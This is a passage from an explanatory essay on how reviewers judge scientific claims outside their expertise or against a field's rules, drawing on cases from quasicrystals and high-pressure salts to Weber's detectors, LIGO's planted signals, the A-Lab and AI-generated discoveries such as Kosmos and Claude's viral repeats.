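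Li (2017) had such a record, though an imperfect one. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* studied grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and estimated the quality of funded and unfunded projects from related publications and their citations. Reviewers whose work was close to an application judged its quality better, but they also favoured applications in their own area. The gain in information slightly outweighed the bias. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications as a committee, which may be why they favoured nearby work while Boudreau's anonymous scorers marked it down.

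If both findings hold for scientific claims, reviewers could make both kinds of error on a claim that joins two distant fields. Each reviewer may be too generous about the half she knows less well, which leads to false acceptances. She may also mark the claim down because the combination is new, which leads to false rejections. An editor cannot correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, since the two effects push in opposite directions.

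Expertise in a subject helps only if the field has reliable knowledge. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. Experts forecasting for regions outside their speciality did about as well as the specialists. The gap in GPQA was large because its questions concern settled science, which specialists know and outsiders don't. For a new phenomenon, specialists may be in much the same position as Tetlock's regional experts, and their greater confidence would then be a poor guide.

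### Whether reviewers notice that they have left their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the name "epistemic trespassers" to people who are competent in one field but pass judgment on questions in another, where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. People tend to take a famous chemist's opinion on medicine more seriously than they should, and the chemist may overrate it too.

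Ballantyne also discusses "hybridized questions", which require evidence and skills from more than one field. Almost anyone who answers such a question alone is trespassing. Swanson trespassed when he proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, and so did any circulation specialist who judged the oil's chemistry. Trespassing is therefore unavoidable for claims that span fields, and a ban on it would have excluded Swanson. Ballantyne advises experts to be more modest about such questions and to work with people who have the missing competence.

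This advice helps only people who know when they are outside their own field. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) gave participants a list of personal finance terms, some of them invented. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. In another experiment, an easy quiz raised some participants' opinion of their own geography knowledge, and they then claimed to be familiar with more nonexistent places than other participants did.

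The participants in these experiments were not professional reviewers, and most of the results concern how expert people feel. A study of actual experts, however, suggests that they can tell when their predictions are reliable. *SciPredict*, a benchmark from Scale AI, asked scientists to predict the outcomes of experiments and to say whether each outcome could be predicted without running the experiment. They were right about 80% of the time when they considered prediction feasible and about 5% when they considered it infeasible. AI models were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence.

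The scientists in *SciPredict* had to rate the feasibility of every question, which most journals and the rules of Humanity's Last Exam do not require. This may explain part of the difference between the studies, although no experiment has yet compared the same reviewers with and without the feasibility rating. The questions in *SciPredict* also had known answers. It is uncertain whether experts would recognise their limits as well when a claim looks familiar but belongs to another field, which is where Ballantyne expects trespassers to go wrong.

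### How experts graded the statements of Kosmos

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and summarises its findings in three or four reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to grade the accuracy of each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The experts judged 79.4% to be accurate. The results differed by type of statement, as the table below shows. Its numbers of statements are calculated from the published percentages.

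| Type of statement | What the expert did | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same dataset | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Decided whether the inference was reasonable, given the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The grading worked best for data analysis. One expert found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice in a study, which made a weak correlation look strong. A grader who knows little about the biology can still catch this kind of error by repeating the analysis, but that would not reveal a problem with the dataset itself.

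New scientific claims are most likely to appear in the interpretations, which the experts had the least evidence for judging. They were instructed to assume that the summary of the results was correct and not to analyse any data, so "accurate" in this row means only that the statement was a reasonable inference. A reasonable proposed mechanism can still be false, so the share of interpretations that are true could be well below 58%. With only 19 statements, the uncertainty from chance alone is also wide, from about 36% to 77%.

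The experts could initially mark a statement as supported, refuted or unsure. The instructions for data analysis allowed "unsure" if the expert did not know how to do the analysis, if the results were unclear, or if the claim was ambiguous or lacked key information. An "unsure" rating could therefore reflect a limit of the reviewer, a limit of the evidence or a fault in the statement.

Mitchener and colleagues then reviewed every "unsure" answer to find which problem had caused it. If the statement was badly worded or incomplete, they clarified it and asked the expert for a definite verdict. In describing their method, they do not explain what they did if the expert had been unable to perform the analysis, or how many answers were unsure. All 102 statements appear in the final results as either accurate or inaccurate.

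Some statements classed as refuted seem to have been only uncertain. In one dataset, the brains of cooled mice contained a slightly larger share of certain unsaturated fats (31.0%) than the brains of mice kept warm (30.0%), with untreated mice in between. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could help preserve cell membranes in the cold. The expert doubted that such a small difference mattered, thought part of the claim was impossible to evaluate, and concluded, "We just don't have enough information." Mitchener and colleagues present this as an example of a refuted statement, although the expert gave good reasons not to accept the claim and no reason to think it false.

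This design could hardly have revealed a claim that nobody could judge, because reviewers would have marked it "unsure", and the procedure was set up to replace that answer with a verdict. The data also came from research groups that already worked on the subjects, so suitable experts were available for nearly everything. Experts graded one sentence at a time, so they could approve each statement in an argument without deciding whether the statements added up to a discovery. Mitchener and colleagues count three or four such arguments in a single report, with about 25 claims each. They also say that there is no reliable automated way to judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important, and that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable results.

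Reviewers can record what they could not settle, as in *HLE-Verified*, a later revision of Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own specialists. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and marked the other 689 (28%) as uncertain.

Zhai and colleagues put a question in the uncertain group if settling it would have required unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source, agreement among experts who still disagreed, or knowledge that the team did not have. They also included questions from subjects in which correct answers depend on disputed conventions. Each question in the group has one label for the source of the uncertainty and another for the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Many of the 28% may only need a specialist whom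 the team did not have, so the figure does not estimate how many questions are beyond all experts. Researchers could check this by consulting the kinds of specialist listed in the labels.

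## What happens when a claim breaks the rules that experts rely on?

A specialist in the right field can still misjudge a claim that breaks one of the field's rules. Scientists draw many of these rules from cases they have studied, and a rule can fail under different conditions. A reviewer who applies it anyway will tend to err by rejecting true claims, since the rule counts against every claim that breaks it.

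### Salt with the wrong formula

A sodium atom easily gives up one electron and a chlorine atom easily takes one, so they combine one to one as NaCl, or table salt. Chemists call this charge balance. At ordinary pressure, NaCl is the only stable compound of sodium and chlorine, and most chemists would assume a formula such as NaCl3 was a misprint.

Zhang, Oganov and colleagues (2013), in *Unexpected stable stoichiometries of sodium chlorides*, calculated whether sodium and chlorine still combine only in a one-to-one ratio under high pressure. If we ignore temperature, the most stable arrangement of atoms at pressure P is the one with the lowest enthalpy, H = E + PV, where E is the energy and V the volume. At atmospheric pressure, reducing the volume by one cubic ångström per atom lowers the PV term by less than a millionth of an electronvolt per atom. At 100 gigapascals (GPa), about a million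 times atmospheric pressure, the same reduction lowers it by 0.62 electronvolts per atom, enough to compete with chemical bonds. A dense compound can then be stable even if its formula looks wrong.

The harder problem is knowing which arrangements to calculate. Oganov (2018) estimated in *How we discovered forbidden chemistry* that ten atoms can form about 10¹¹ different structures, which would take a thousand years to compute, and that twenty atoms would take 10¹⁷ years. His group therefore used an evolutionary algorithm called USPEX, which generates a set of structures, calculates the enthalpy of each with DFT, discards the worst, and makes the next set by combining and altering the best. For sodium and chlorine, it could choose any number of each atom, up to 16 in the unit cell, without having to balance the charges.

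The search found five new compounds that should be stable under pressure, namely NaCl3 above 20 GPa, Na3Cl above 77, Na2Cl above 100, Na3Cl2 above 120 and NaCl7 above 142. To make the first two, the team squeezed salt with extra chlorine or sodium between two diamonds at up to 80 GPa and heated the sample with a laser. X-ray diffraction showed both compounds, with unit cells close to the predicted sizes. The other three need higher pressures than the experiment reached.

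Earlier experimenters had compressed salt to 304 GPa without seeing any of the new compounds. NaCl stays stable throughout that range, so compression alone produces nothing new. A reaction also needs heat and a surplus of one element. According to Science News' *Salt spices up chemistry*, chemists had expected pressure to change the type of bond in salt, but the new compounds went further. Someone who trusted charge balance had little reason to add the extra chlorine. Chemical Processing's *Researcher Proves Rules of Chemistry Can Be Broken* quotes Oganov on such rules: "‘Impossible’ really means that the energy is going to be high."

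Helium is a second example. It holds its electrons more tightly than any other element and has no tendency to accept more. Dong, Oganov and colleagues used the same algorithm to predict that Na2He would be stable above 160 GPa, and detected it in the laboratory from 113 GPa upwards (*Stable Compound of Helium and Sodium at High Pressure*, 2013; journal version 2017).

Na2He breaks the rule about helium less than its formula suggests. The sodium atoms form a grid of cubes, and helium atoms fill every other cube. Each helium atom pushes electrons into the neighbouring empty cubes, where pairs of electrons hold the surrounding sodium atoms together. The calculations show no important bond between sodium and helium. Helium still doesn't bond in any ordinary sense, but it was a mistake to infer that it could not be part of a stable compound. If the electron pairs count as negative ions, the crystal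 also satisfies two rules for ionic crystals that Linus Pauling published in 1929.

### Shechtman's quasicrystals and Pauling's objection

On 8 April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist on sabbatical at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots in rings of ten. Sharp spots indicated a crystal, but crystallographers believed that no crystal could have five-fold or ten-fold symmetry.

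Their belief rested on a theorem about patterns that repeat at regular intervals. If a rotation through an angle θ leaves such a pattern unchanged, it moves every point of the pattern's grid onto a grid point. Mathematicians can therefore write the rotation as a square table (a matrix) of whole numbers. For a rotation in a plane, the numbers on the table's diagonal add up to 2 cos θ, and this sum must be a whole number. The only possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which correspond to rotations of 180°, 120°, 90°, 60° and a full turn. A five-fold rotation, 72°, gives 0.618, and a ten-fold rotation, 36°, gives 1.618.

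The theorem is correct, but the assumption that only a repeating pattern can produce sharp diffraction spots was wrong. It had held for every crystal examined since X-ray diffraction began in 1912. The atoms in Shechtman's alloy follow an exact order that never repeats. The physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had been working on the theory of such arrangements since 1981, drawing on the mathematics of non-repeating tilings, and named them quasicrystals.

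Shechtman's colleagues did not know this. The head of his research group asked him to leave, and the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected his paper. *Physical Review Letters* published a revised version with three co-authors in November 1984, two and a half years after the observation.

Shechtman's best-known opponent was Pauling, who was judging a claim in his own field, unlike with vitamin C. Pauling thought the sample consisted of twins, ordinary crystals joined at fixed angles. Five crystals around a shared edge, each turned about 72° from the next, can produce a false five-fold pattern, and twins had explained such patterns before. Shechtman had looked for twins in 1982 and found none, but Pauling could keep his explanation by proposing a larger unit cell. The spacings in the pattern involve the golden ratio, 1.618..., which is not a ratio of whole numbers, but 8/5, 13/8 and 21/13 get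 increasingly close to it. A repeating crystal with a large enough cell can therefore match any measurement of limited precision. By 1987, Pauling was proposing a cubic cell of 820 atoms.

In the same year, researchers in Japan and France grew quasicrystals large enough for X-ray diffraction. The better measurements made Pauling's cells harder to defend, and most crystallographers changed their minds, though Pauling, who died in 1994, never did. In 1992, the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal as any solid whose diffraction pattern consists essentially of sharp spots. The old definition required repetition, which made "a crystal with five-fold symmetry" a contradiction, so a reviewer could reject the claim without looking at the data. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

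### When a rule should outweigh a prediction

Famous cases make rule-breaking claims look more reliable than they are, because people rarely write about the failures, such as five-fold patterns that turned out to come from twinned crystals. Most predictions that break a well-tested rule are probably wrong, although nobody seems to have counted them. Dong and colleagues searched for compounds of helium with each of at least nine elements, including oxygen, fluorine and potassium, and found that only sodium readily formed one at pressures that experimenters can hold steady. They also tested combinations of potassium and neon, whose atoms have an even better size ratio for the same structure, and found every such compound "massively unstable".

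Bayes' rule shows how to weigh a field's rule against a model's prediction. In terms of odds,

odds that the claim is true after the prediction = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the model predicts stability for stable compounds, divided by the rate at which it does so for unstable ones. Like d′, it measures how informative a prediction is, and a value of 1 means the prediction gives no information about whether the compound is stable.

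*Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for estimating how much a model's prediction that a compound is stable raises the odds that it is. The paper tests machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are trained on DFT results to predict the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and the forces on them, much faster than DFT can. The test set contained about 180,000 compounds, built by swapping elements in known structures. Of these, 21.5% were stable when compared with known compounds from the Materials Project, and 12.5% were stable when compared with a larger database called Alexandria. Of the compounds that the best existing potential predicted to be stable, 84% were stable by the first comparison and 75% by the second. The prediction therefore raised the odds of stability from 0.27 to 5.25 by the first comparison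 and from 0.14 to 3 by the second, which gives likelihood ratios of about 19 and 21.

The table shows how a ratio of 20 changes the chance that a claim is true, for different starting chances. The last column uses an illustrative ratio of 3 for a less reliable model.

| Chance that the claim is true before the prediction | After it, with a ratio of 20 | After it, with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
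| 20% (similar to known compounds) | 83% | 43% |
| 1% (breaks a fairly reliable rule) | 17% | 3% |
| 0.1% (breaks a very reliable rule) | 2% | 0.3% |

If the ratio is 20, a reviewer should side with the rule when the claim has less than about a 5% chance of being true under that rule, and with the model otherwise. If the ratio is 3, the threshold is 25%.

The starting chance that a rule will fail depends on how often people have tested it in similar conditions. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the chance of an exception on the next trial after n trials without one, so a thousand trials would give about 0.1%. Charge balance has held in far more trials than that at ordinary pressure, but it had almost never been tested at 50 GPa with surplus chlorine. It was therefore weak evidence about NaCl3 under those conditions, and a direct calculation was much better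 evidence.

NaCl3 is not evidence that strange formulas can be stable at ordinary pressure, because it decomposes into salt and chlorine below 18 GPa. Na3Cl decomposes below about 20 GPa, and Na2He is unstable below 50 GPa. The valence rules still apply in full to predictions such as TbSmF30, which GNoME's developers listed without invoking high pressure.

Crystallographers who treated five-fold crystals as mathematically impossible made a different error when quasicrystals were discovered. They started from a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could raise, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Pauling's early doubts were more defensible. Twinned crystals could also produce the five-fold pattern, so the first observation had a modest likelihood ratio. But the ratio rose with each test that should have revealed twins and didn't, and by the late 1980s it should have overcome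 even a very small starting probability.

### How models do on unfamiliar chemistry

A model's likelihood ratio will probably fall where a rule becomes unreliable, because both depend on known cases. Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested this on compressed crystals in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*. They used DFT to calculate 190,000 compounds at pressures up to 150 GPa and compared the results with those of eight potentials, most of which had been trained mainly on crystals near ordinary pressure. The table gives the average energy error, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, for three of these potentials and for one that the researchers trained further on compressed crystals.

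| Potential | 0 GPa | 50 GPa | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 33.8 | 116.6 | 346.8 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 163.5 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 4.1 | 16.5 | 41.7 |
| eSEN, further trained on compressed crystals | 24.6 | 23.4 | 32.4 |

The entropy that GNoME's calculations left out amounts to about 60 meV per site when two similar ions mix at 1,000 kelvin. The best potential's error stayed below that level at every pressure but grew tenfold. The extra training improved the model under strong compression but made it worse at ordinary pressure.

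The test by De Breuck and colleagues also shows that good results at one pressure don't identify the best model at another. At 25 GPa, the five published potentials had almost the same average enthalpy error, between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 GPa, their errors ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV. Among the four potentials trained on the same small dataset, the one with the smallest error at ordinary pressure had the largest at 150 GPa. Each calculation started with a crystal close to the right volume, and on average all five potentials moved it further away.

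The researchers also trained two versions of a new potential, one on bulk crystals near ordinary pressure and the other on a larger set that included compressed crystals. The two were equally accurate at ordinary pressure, but at 150 GPa the first had an error of 69 meV and the second had an error of 21 meV. The difference is good evidence that gaps in the training data caused most of the failure.

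Models can also fail on new combinations of familiar parts. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) trained potentials on small organic molecules and tested them on related ones. In one test, they trained the models on alcohols and aldehydes and tested them on carboxylic acids, whose characteristic group combines both. Errors in the predicted forces were often about ten times larger than on new arrangements of the training molecules. In the worst test, where a familiar group appeared twice in a molecule instead of once, errors in energy were up to a thousand times larger. Most models handled longer chains of a familiar type reasonably well. Accuracy on familiar molecules did not reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so a reviewer can't rely on a model's published score when judging its output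 on new chemistry.

*Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested how well models predict the energy needed to split a crystal. A model trained only on catalyst surfaces scored an R² of −2.562, much worse than always guessing the average, which scores 0. Models trained on a broad set of materials scored above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect score.

But a compound that is new to a model may still resemble the examples in its training data. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, compared fourteen potentials with AFLOW, a DFT database that none of them had been trained on, using 1.45 million ordered compounds, nearly all intermetallic. After the researchers corrected for different reference energies, the best potential agreed with AFLOW as closely as another DFT database did. The databases themselves typically differed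 from each other by 6 to 8 meV per atom, though a few large disagreements raised the average to 16 to 30. Like much of GNoME's list, the compounds were mostly new combinations of metals in known structure types. For claims of this kind, a reviewer has fairly good reason to trust the calculated energy, but not the assumption that similar metals occupy separate sites.

### The applicability domain

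Chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure have a name for the region in which a model is reliable: its applicability domain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development made a defined domain one of its five principles for validating such models in 2004. A common way to define it for a linear model is leverage, which measures how far a new compound lies from the training compounds. With a single input x and n training compounds,

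h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of x in the training set and the sum covers all the training compounds. Chemists usually treat a prediction as unreliable if h exceeds 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of inputs.

Suppose a model predicts toxicity from how strongly a chemical prefers fat to water. Its 50 training compounds have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, so their squared deviations from the average add up to 50. A new chemical with a value of 4 has a leverage of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, well below the threshold of 6/50 = 0.12. A chemical with a value of 7 has a leverage of 1/50 + 16/50 = 0.34, which is above the threshold, so the chemist should not rely on the prediction.

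Leverage measures how unfamiliar a compound is to a model, not whether the model's prediction is wrong. NaCl3 would fall outside the domain of any model trained on compounds at ordinary pressure, but so would thousands of formulas that really are impossible. If a company used the domain to discard unusual predictions, it would automate the false rejections that human experts already make. The domain is more useful for deciding which predictions need a DFT calculation or an experiment.

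### Whether a model's uncertainty can replace a reviewer's doubt

A more ambitious approach is to have the model estimate its own error. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) tests three ways to do this. The first, which is similar to an applicability domain, finds the training structures closest to the new one in the potential's internal representation and treats a greater average distance as a sign of greater error. The second trains a small network to predict the spread of the errors. The third trains several small networks together and uses their disagreement to estimate the error.

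The researchers trained these estimators on large collections of crystals, then applied them to a different task, predicting the energy released when a small molecule sticks to a surface. They measured the rank correlation between the estimated uncertainties and the actual errors. A value of 1 would mean the uncertainties ranked the errors perfectly, 0 would mean no relationship, and a negative value would mean the model tended to be more wrong where it was more confident.

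Across the seven datasets, the correlation ranged from negative values to 0.76. Each method gave negative correlations on three or four datasets with the weaker of two potentials and the smaller training set, but on only one with the stronger potential and more data. Further training on examples from the new task made the correlations consistently positive.

The size of the estimated errors was less reliable than their order. A well-calibrated model's 90% intervals contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Researchers usually correct poor calibration by widening or narrowing the intervals until they cover the right share of known errors, but this works only if the new cases resemble those used for the correction. On the surface tasks, some estimators had an average miscalibration above 0.35, on a scale where 0.5 is the worst possible. Schmid and colleagues conclude that calibration for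 unfamiliar cases "remains a major issue". Fixing it requires correct answers from the new region, which a reviewer of an unprecedented claim doesn't have.

Even a well-calibrated error estimate covers only some of the errors a reviewer should look for. These estimators predict how far a potential will be from DFT, so they can't detect errors in DFT itself, which may be wrong for the fluorine in TbSmF30. Checking whether models disagree can also miss errors that the models share. Loew and colleagues found that the potentials they tested systematically underestimated energies under pressure, and models that all err in the same direction can agree closely on a wrong answer.

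Experts can sometimes recognize when a prediction is likely to be wrong, because they know how the method has failed before. Dong and colleagues predicted that Na2He would become stable at 160 GPa, but they expected this figure to be too high because DFT tends to underestimate the stability of crystals in which electrons settle between the atoms. It had predicted a similar change in pure sodium at 273 GPa, while experiments found it at 195 GPa. Their expectation was confirmed when an experiment found Na2He at 113 GPa.

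## Can an experiment settle a claim about a new phenomenon?

A laboratory test may settle a machine claim that no reviewer can judge, provided scientists know how to interpret the result. An experiment settled whether Na2He existed because physicists already knew how to read X-ray patterns from other crystals. When the phenomenon itself is new, they may have no such experience with the test, and a dispute about the result can become a dispute about the apparatus.

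### Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

In 1969, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when heavy bodies accelerate. His detectors were solid aluminium cylinders about 1.5 metres long. A passing wave should stretch and squeeze a cylinder and set it ringing. Crystals glued around the cylinder's middle turned the vibration into a voltage. The movement he was looking for was so small, less than the width of an atomic nucleus, that the random motion of the cylinder's atoms also produced a steady stream of pulses.

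Weber therefore ran one cylinder in Maryland and another near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for pulses that arrived together. Some will do so by chance. If the detectors record r₁ and r₂ pulses a day, and two pulses count as simultaneous when they fall within a window of w seconds, chance produces about

r₁ × r₂ × w / 86,400

coincidences a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds. With 100 pulses a day at each site and a window of half a second, that is 0.06 a day, or one every 17 days. Weber could also measure the chance rate by shifting one record in time and counting again, because no wave could cause a match between pulses recorded minutes apart. He found more matches without a shift than with one.

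Theorists soon calculated that if the waves came from the centre of the Galaxy and were as strong as Weber's results implied, the Galaxy would be losing mass too fast to have survived to its present age. In the early 1970s, several groups in the United States and Europe built their own detectors and found no excess of coincidences. But Weber could answer that each null result showed only that one detector had recorded nothing. The other detectors differed from his in their electronics or methods of analysis, and any difference might have made them less sensitive.

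### The experimenters' regress

In *Gravity's Ghost*, the sociologist Collins (2011) recalls interviewing scientists across North America about this dispute in 1972. He returned in 1975 and collected the reasons they gave for changing their views. The physicists disagreed about which experiments were any good, and Weber's critics sometimes thought little of each other's null results.

Collins saw a circle in the position of physicists looking for gravitational waves. They need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth. To find out whether a detector is good, they would like to check that it gives the right answer, but they don't yet know whether the right answer is to detect waves or to detect nothing. In Collins's view, as Franklin (1999) describes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, a correct result is one from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus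 is one that gives the correct result.

Most experiments avoid the circle because people agree on what success looks like. In *Changing Order*, the book that set out the argument, Collins also studied the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins used the laser as his example of science in its normal phase. Someone who built the laser badly would find out at once, because the beam would not vaporise concrete. Nobody had a comparable way to tell whether a gravitational-wave detector worked.

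Collins asked how the physicists reached agreement if no experiment could settle the question. He attributed much of it to social factors, such as the experimenters' reputations and how forcefully they argued. He was not arguing that Weber was right.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thought the critics had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim, including their calibration results. The critics applied electrical pulses of known energy to their cylinders and checked that the pulses appeared in the output. Their usual method of analysis found these pulses more reliably than Weber's did. Weber accepted this but replied that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would be better at detecting. Some of the critics then analysed their own data by his method and still found nothing.

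Other objections did not depend on what a gravitational wave looks like. Weber had compared his records with another group's and reported coincidences, but the two sets of data had been taken four hours apart. His method had therefore found an excess that gravitational waves could not have caused. According to Nautilus, critics also asked whether his apparatus could produce coincidences as narrow in time as those he claimed. Many suspected that he had adjusted his thresholds until an excess appeared. Trying 20 independent settings on pure noise gives a 64% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05.

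Collins replied that calibrating a gravitational-wave detector with an electrical pulse assumes that the pulse acts on the cylinder as a wave would. On a Cardiff University site that summarises his fieldwork, Collins argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting this assumption. Weber could also have rejected two calibrations that used gravity itself, one of them with rotating dumb-bells. In both, a nearby moving mass pulled directly on the cylinder, which is not the same as a wave arriving from far away.

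Both arguments are partly right. No calibration could prove that a real wave would act like the pulses, so the critics' null results rested on an assumption that Weber was free to reject. But if he had rejected it, he would also have lost his main reason for thinking that his own cylinders could detect waves. The four-hour error would have counted against him whatever he thought about calibration. It showed a fault in his method regardless of the right answer about the waves, so the regress does not apply to it.

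By 1975 hardly any physicists believed that Weber had seen gravitational waves. He never changed his mind, and died in 2000.

### Signals planted in LIGO's data

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) replaced the cylinders with lasers. Each of its two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, compares the lengths of two four-kilometre tunnels. After Weber, the physicists who ran LIGO wanted evidence that their own judgment was sound, so they had a few colleagues secretly plant false signals by moving the detectors' mirrors just as a passing wave would. Everyone else knew only that this might happen.

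The collaboration spent many months on a candidate from September 2007 and judged it too weak to announce as a discovery. It turned out to be a planted signal. On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a much stronger one, apparently from two massive objects spiralling together. The analysts used Weber's method to measure how often noise alone would produce a coincidence. They shifted one detector's record by more than a hundredth of a second, the longest a wave could take to travel between the sites. Each shift gives another stretch of data that cannot contain a real coincidence. With 100 days of records and 10,000 shifts, for example, analysts can study about 2,700 years of artificial background. They estimated that noise would produce a signal like the 2010 one about once in 7,000 years.

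The collaboration wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, its members opened the envelope that listed the planted signals, and the 2010 event was on the list. By the time a real signal arrived in September 2015, their procedure had passed a realistic test. The leaders' first task was to make sure nobody had planted this one too.

The same approach could measure how well people judge machine claims. An organiser could mix known true and known false claims with an AI system's output, without telling the reviewers which were which, and calculate d′ from their judgements. Blind prediction contests also hide the answers from participants. The shifted records are even easier to imitate. A team that uses an AI system to find patterns in data can run it on scrambled data, where every pattern it reports is false.

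But the LIGO team knew what signals to plant because general relativity predicts the shape of the waves in detail. For a claim that fits no theory, organisers can plant only things that somebody already understands. Reviewers who do well on those may still fail on the claim itself, which is a form of Collins's objection to calibration. Scrambled data avoids part of this problem, since organisers need to know only which structure the scrambling destroys. But it shows only how often a method raises false alarms, not whether the method would miss something strange.

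### Reading the A-Lab's X-ray patterns

Some disputes about experiments differ from Weber's. In November 2023, the team at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The standard way to analyse a product's diffraction pattern is Rietveld refinement, in which a chemist adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. Leeman and colleagues found that the software had often accepted poor matches. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds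 in which different metals shared sites, whereas the predictions had put each metal on its own site.

A chemist can often test for that difference. Suppose metals A and B alternate along a row of atoms. The spacing between identical atoms is then twice as long as it would be if the metals were mixed, which adds extra peaks to the pattern. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the strength of an extra peak compared with a main one is roughly

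(difference in electrons between A and B)² / (sum of their electrons)².

For magnesium and nickel, which have 12 and 28 electrons, this is 16²/40², or 16%, and the peaks should be easy to see. For samarium and terbium, with 62 and 65, it is 3²/127², or about 0.06%, which an ordinary measurement would probably miss. The absence of extra peaks therefore means that magnesium and nickel are almost certainly mixed, but it is little help with samarium and terbium, where a chemist has to rely on the rule that such similar metals do not separate.

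Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, acknowledged that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The two sides disagreed about the quality of the analysis and how much to claim from it, but they agreed on what an X-ray pattern is and what an ordered crystal should look like in one. Hundreds of chemists who had never worked on these compounds could look at the same data and form an opinion.

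### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

An AI system's discovery in biology came closer to a new phenomenon. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on 20.

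An agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside one group of these enzymes. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for gene editing. In CRISPR, cells copy a similar row into short RNAs, which direct a protein to the DNA it should cut. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It contains the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and the row of repeats.

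Any biologist can check that the repeats exist by counting them in the genome of MarsHill, one of the viruses that carry them. The genome has been public since 2021. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), the paper that published it identified the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene.

Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the same search ten more times and none of the runs found the repeats. When other groups failed to repeat Weber's result, people doubted that he had detected gravitational waves, because his pulses had left nothing behind to examine. Anthropic's failed runs cast doubt only on the search, because the repeats are still in the database to examine. If each run had a 26% chance of finding them, all ten would miss them about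 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower than 26%. Similar searches may therefore be missing many other patterns. Researchers could measure how many by planting artificial repeats in the database, as LIGO's physicists planted signals.

It is harder to tell what ART does. Anthropic's biologists started with another team's 2022 measurements of bacteria infected with a related virus. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that 15 minutes after infection, short RNAs from the repeats made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the virus. The biologists then put the repeats into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and found short RNAs there too. Cells therefore copy the repeats, but Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the enzyme is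 active or that it uses these RNAs. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results are preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

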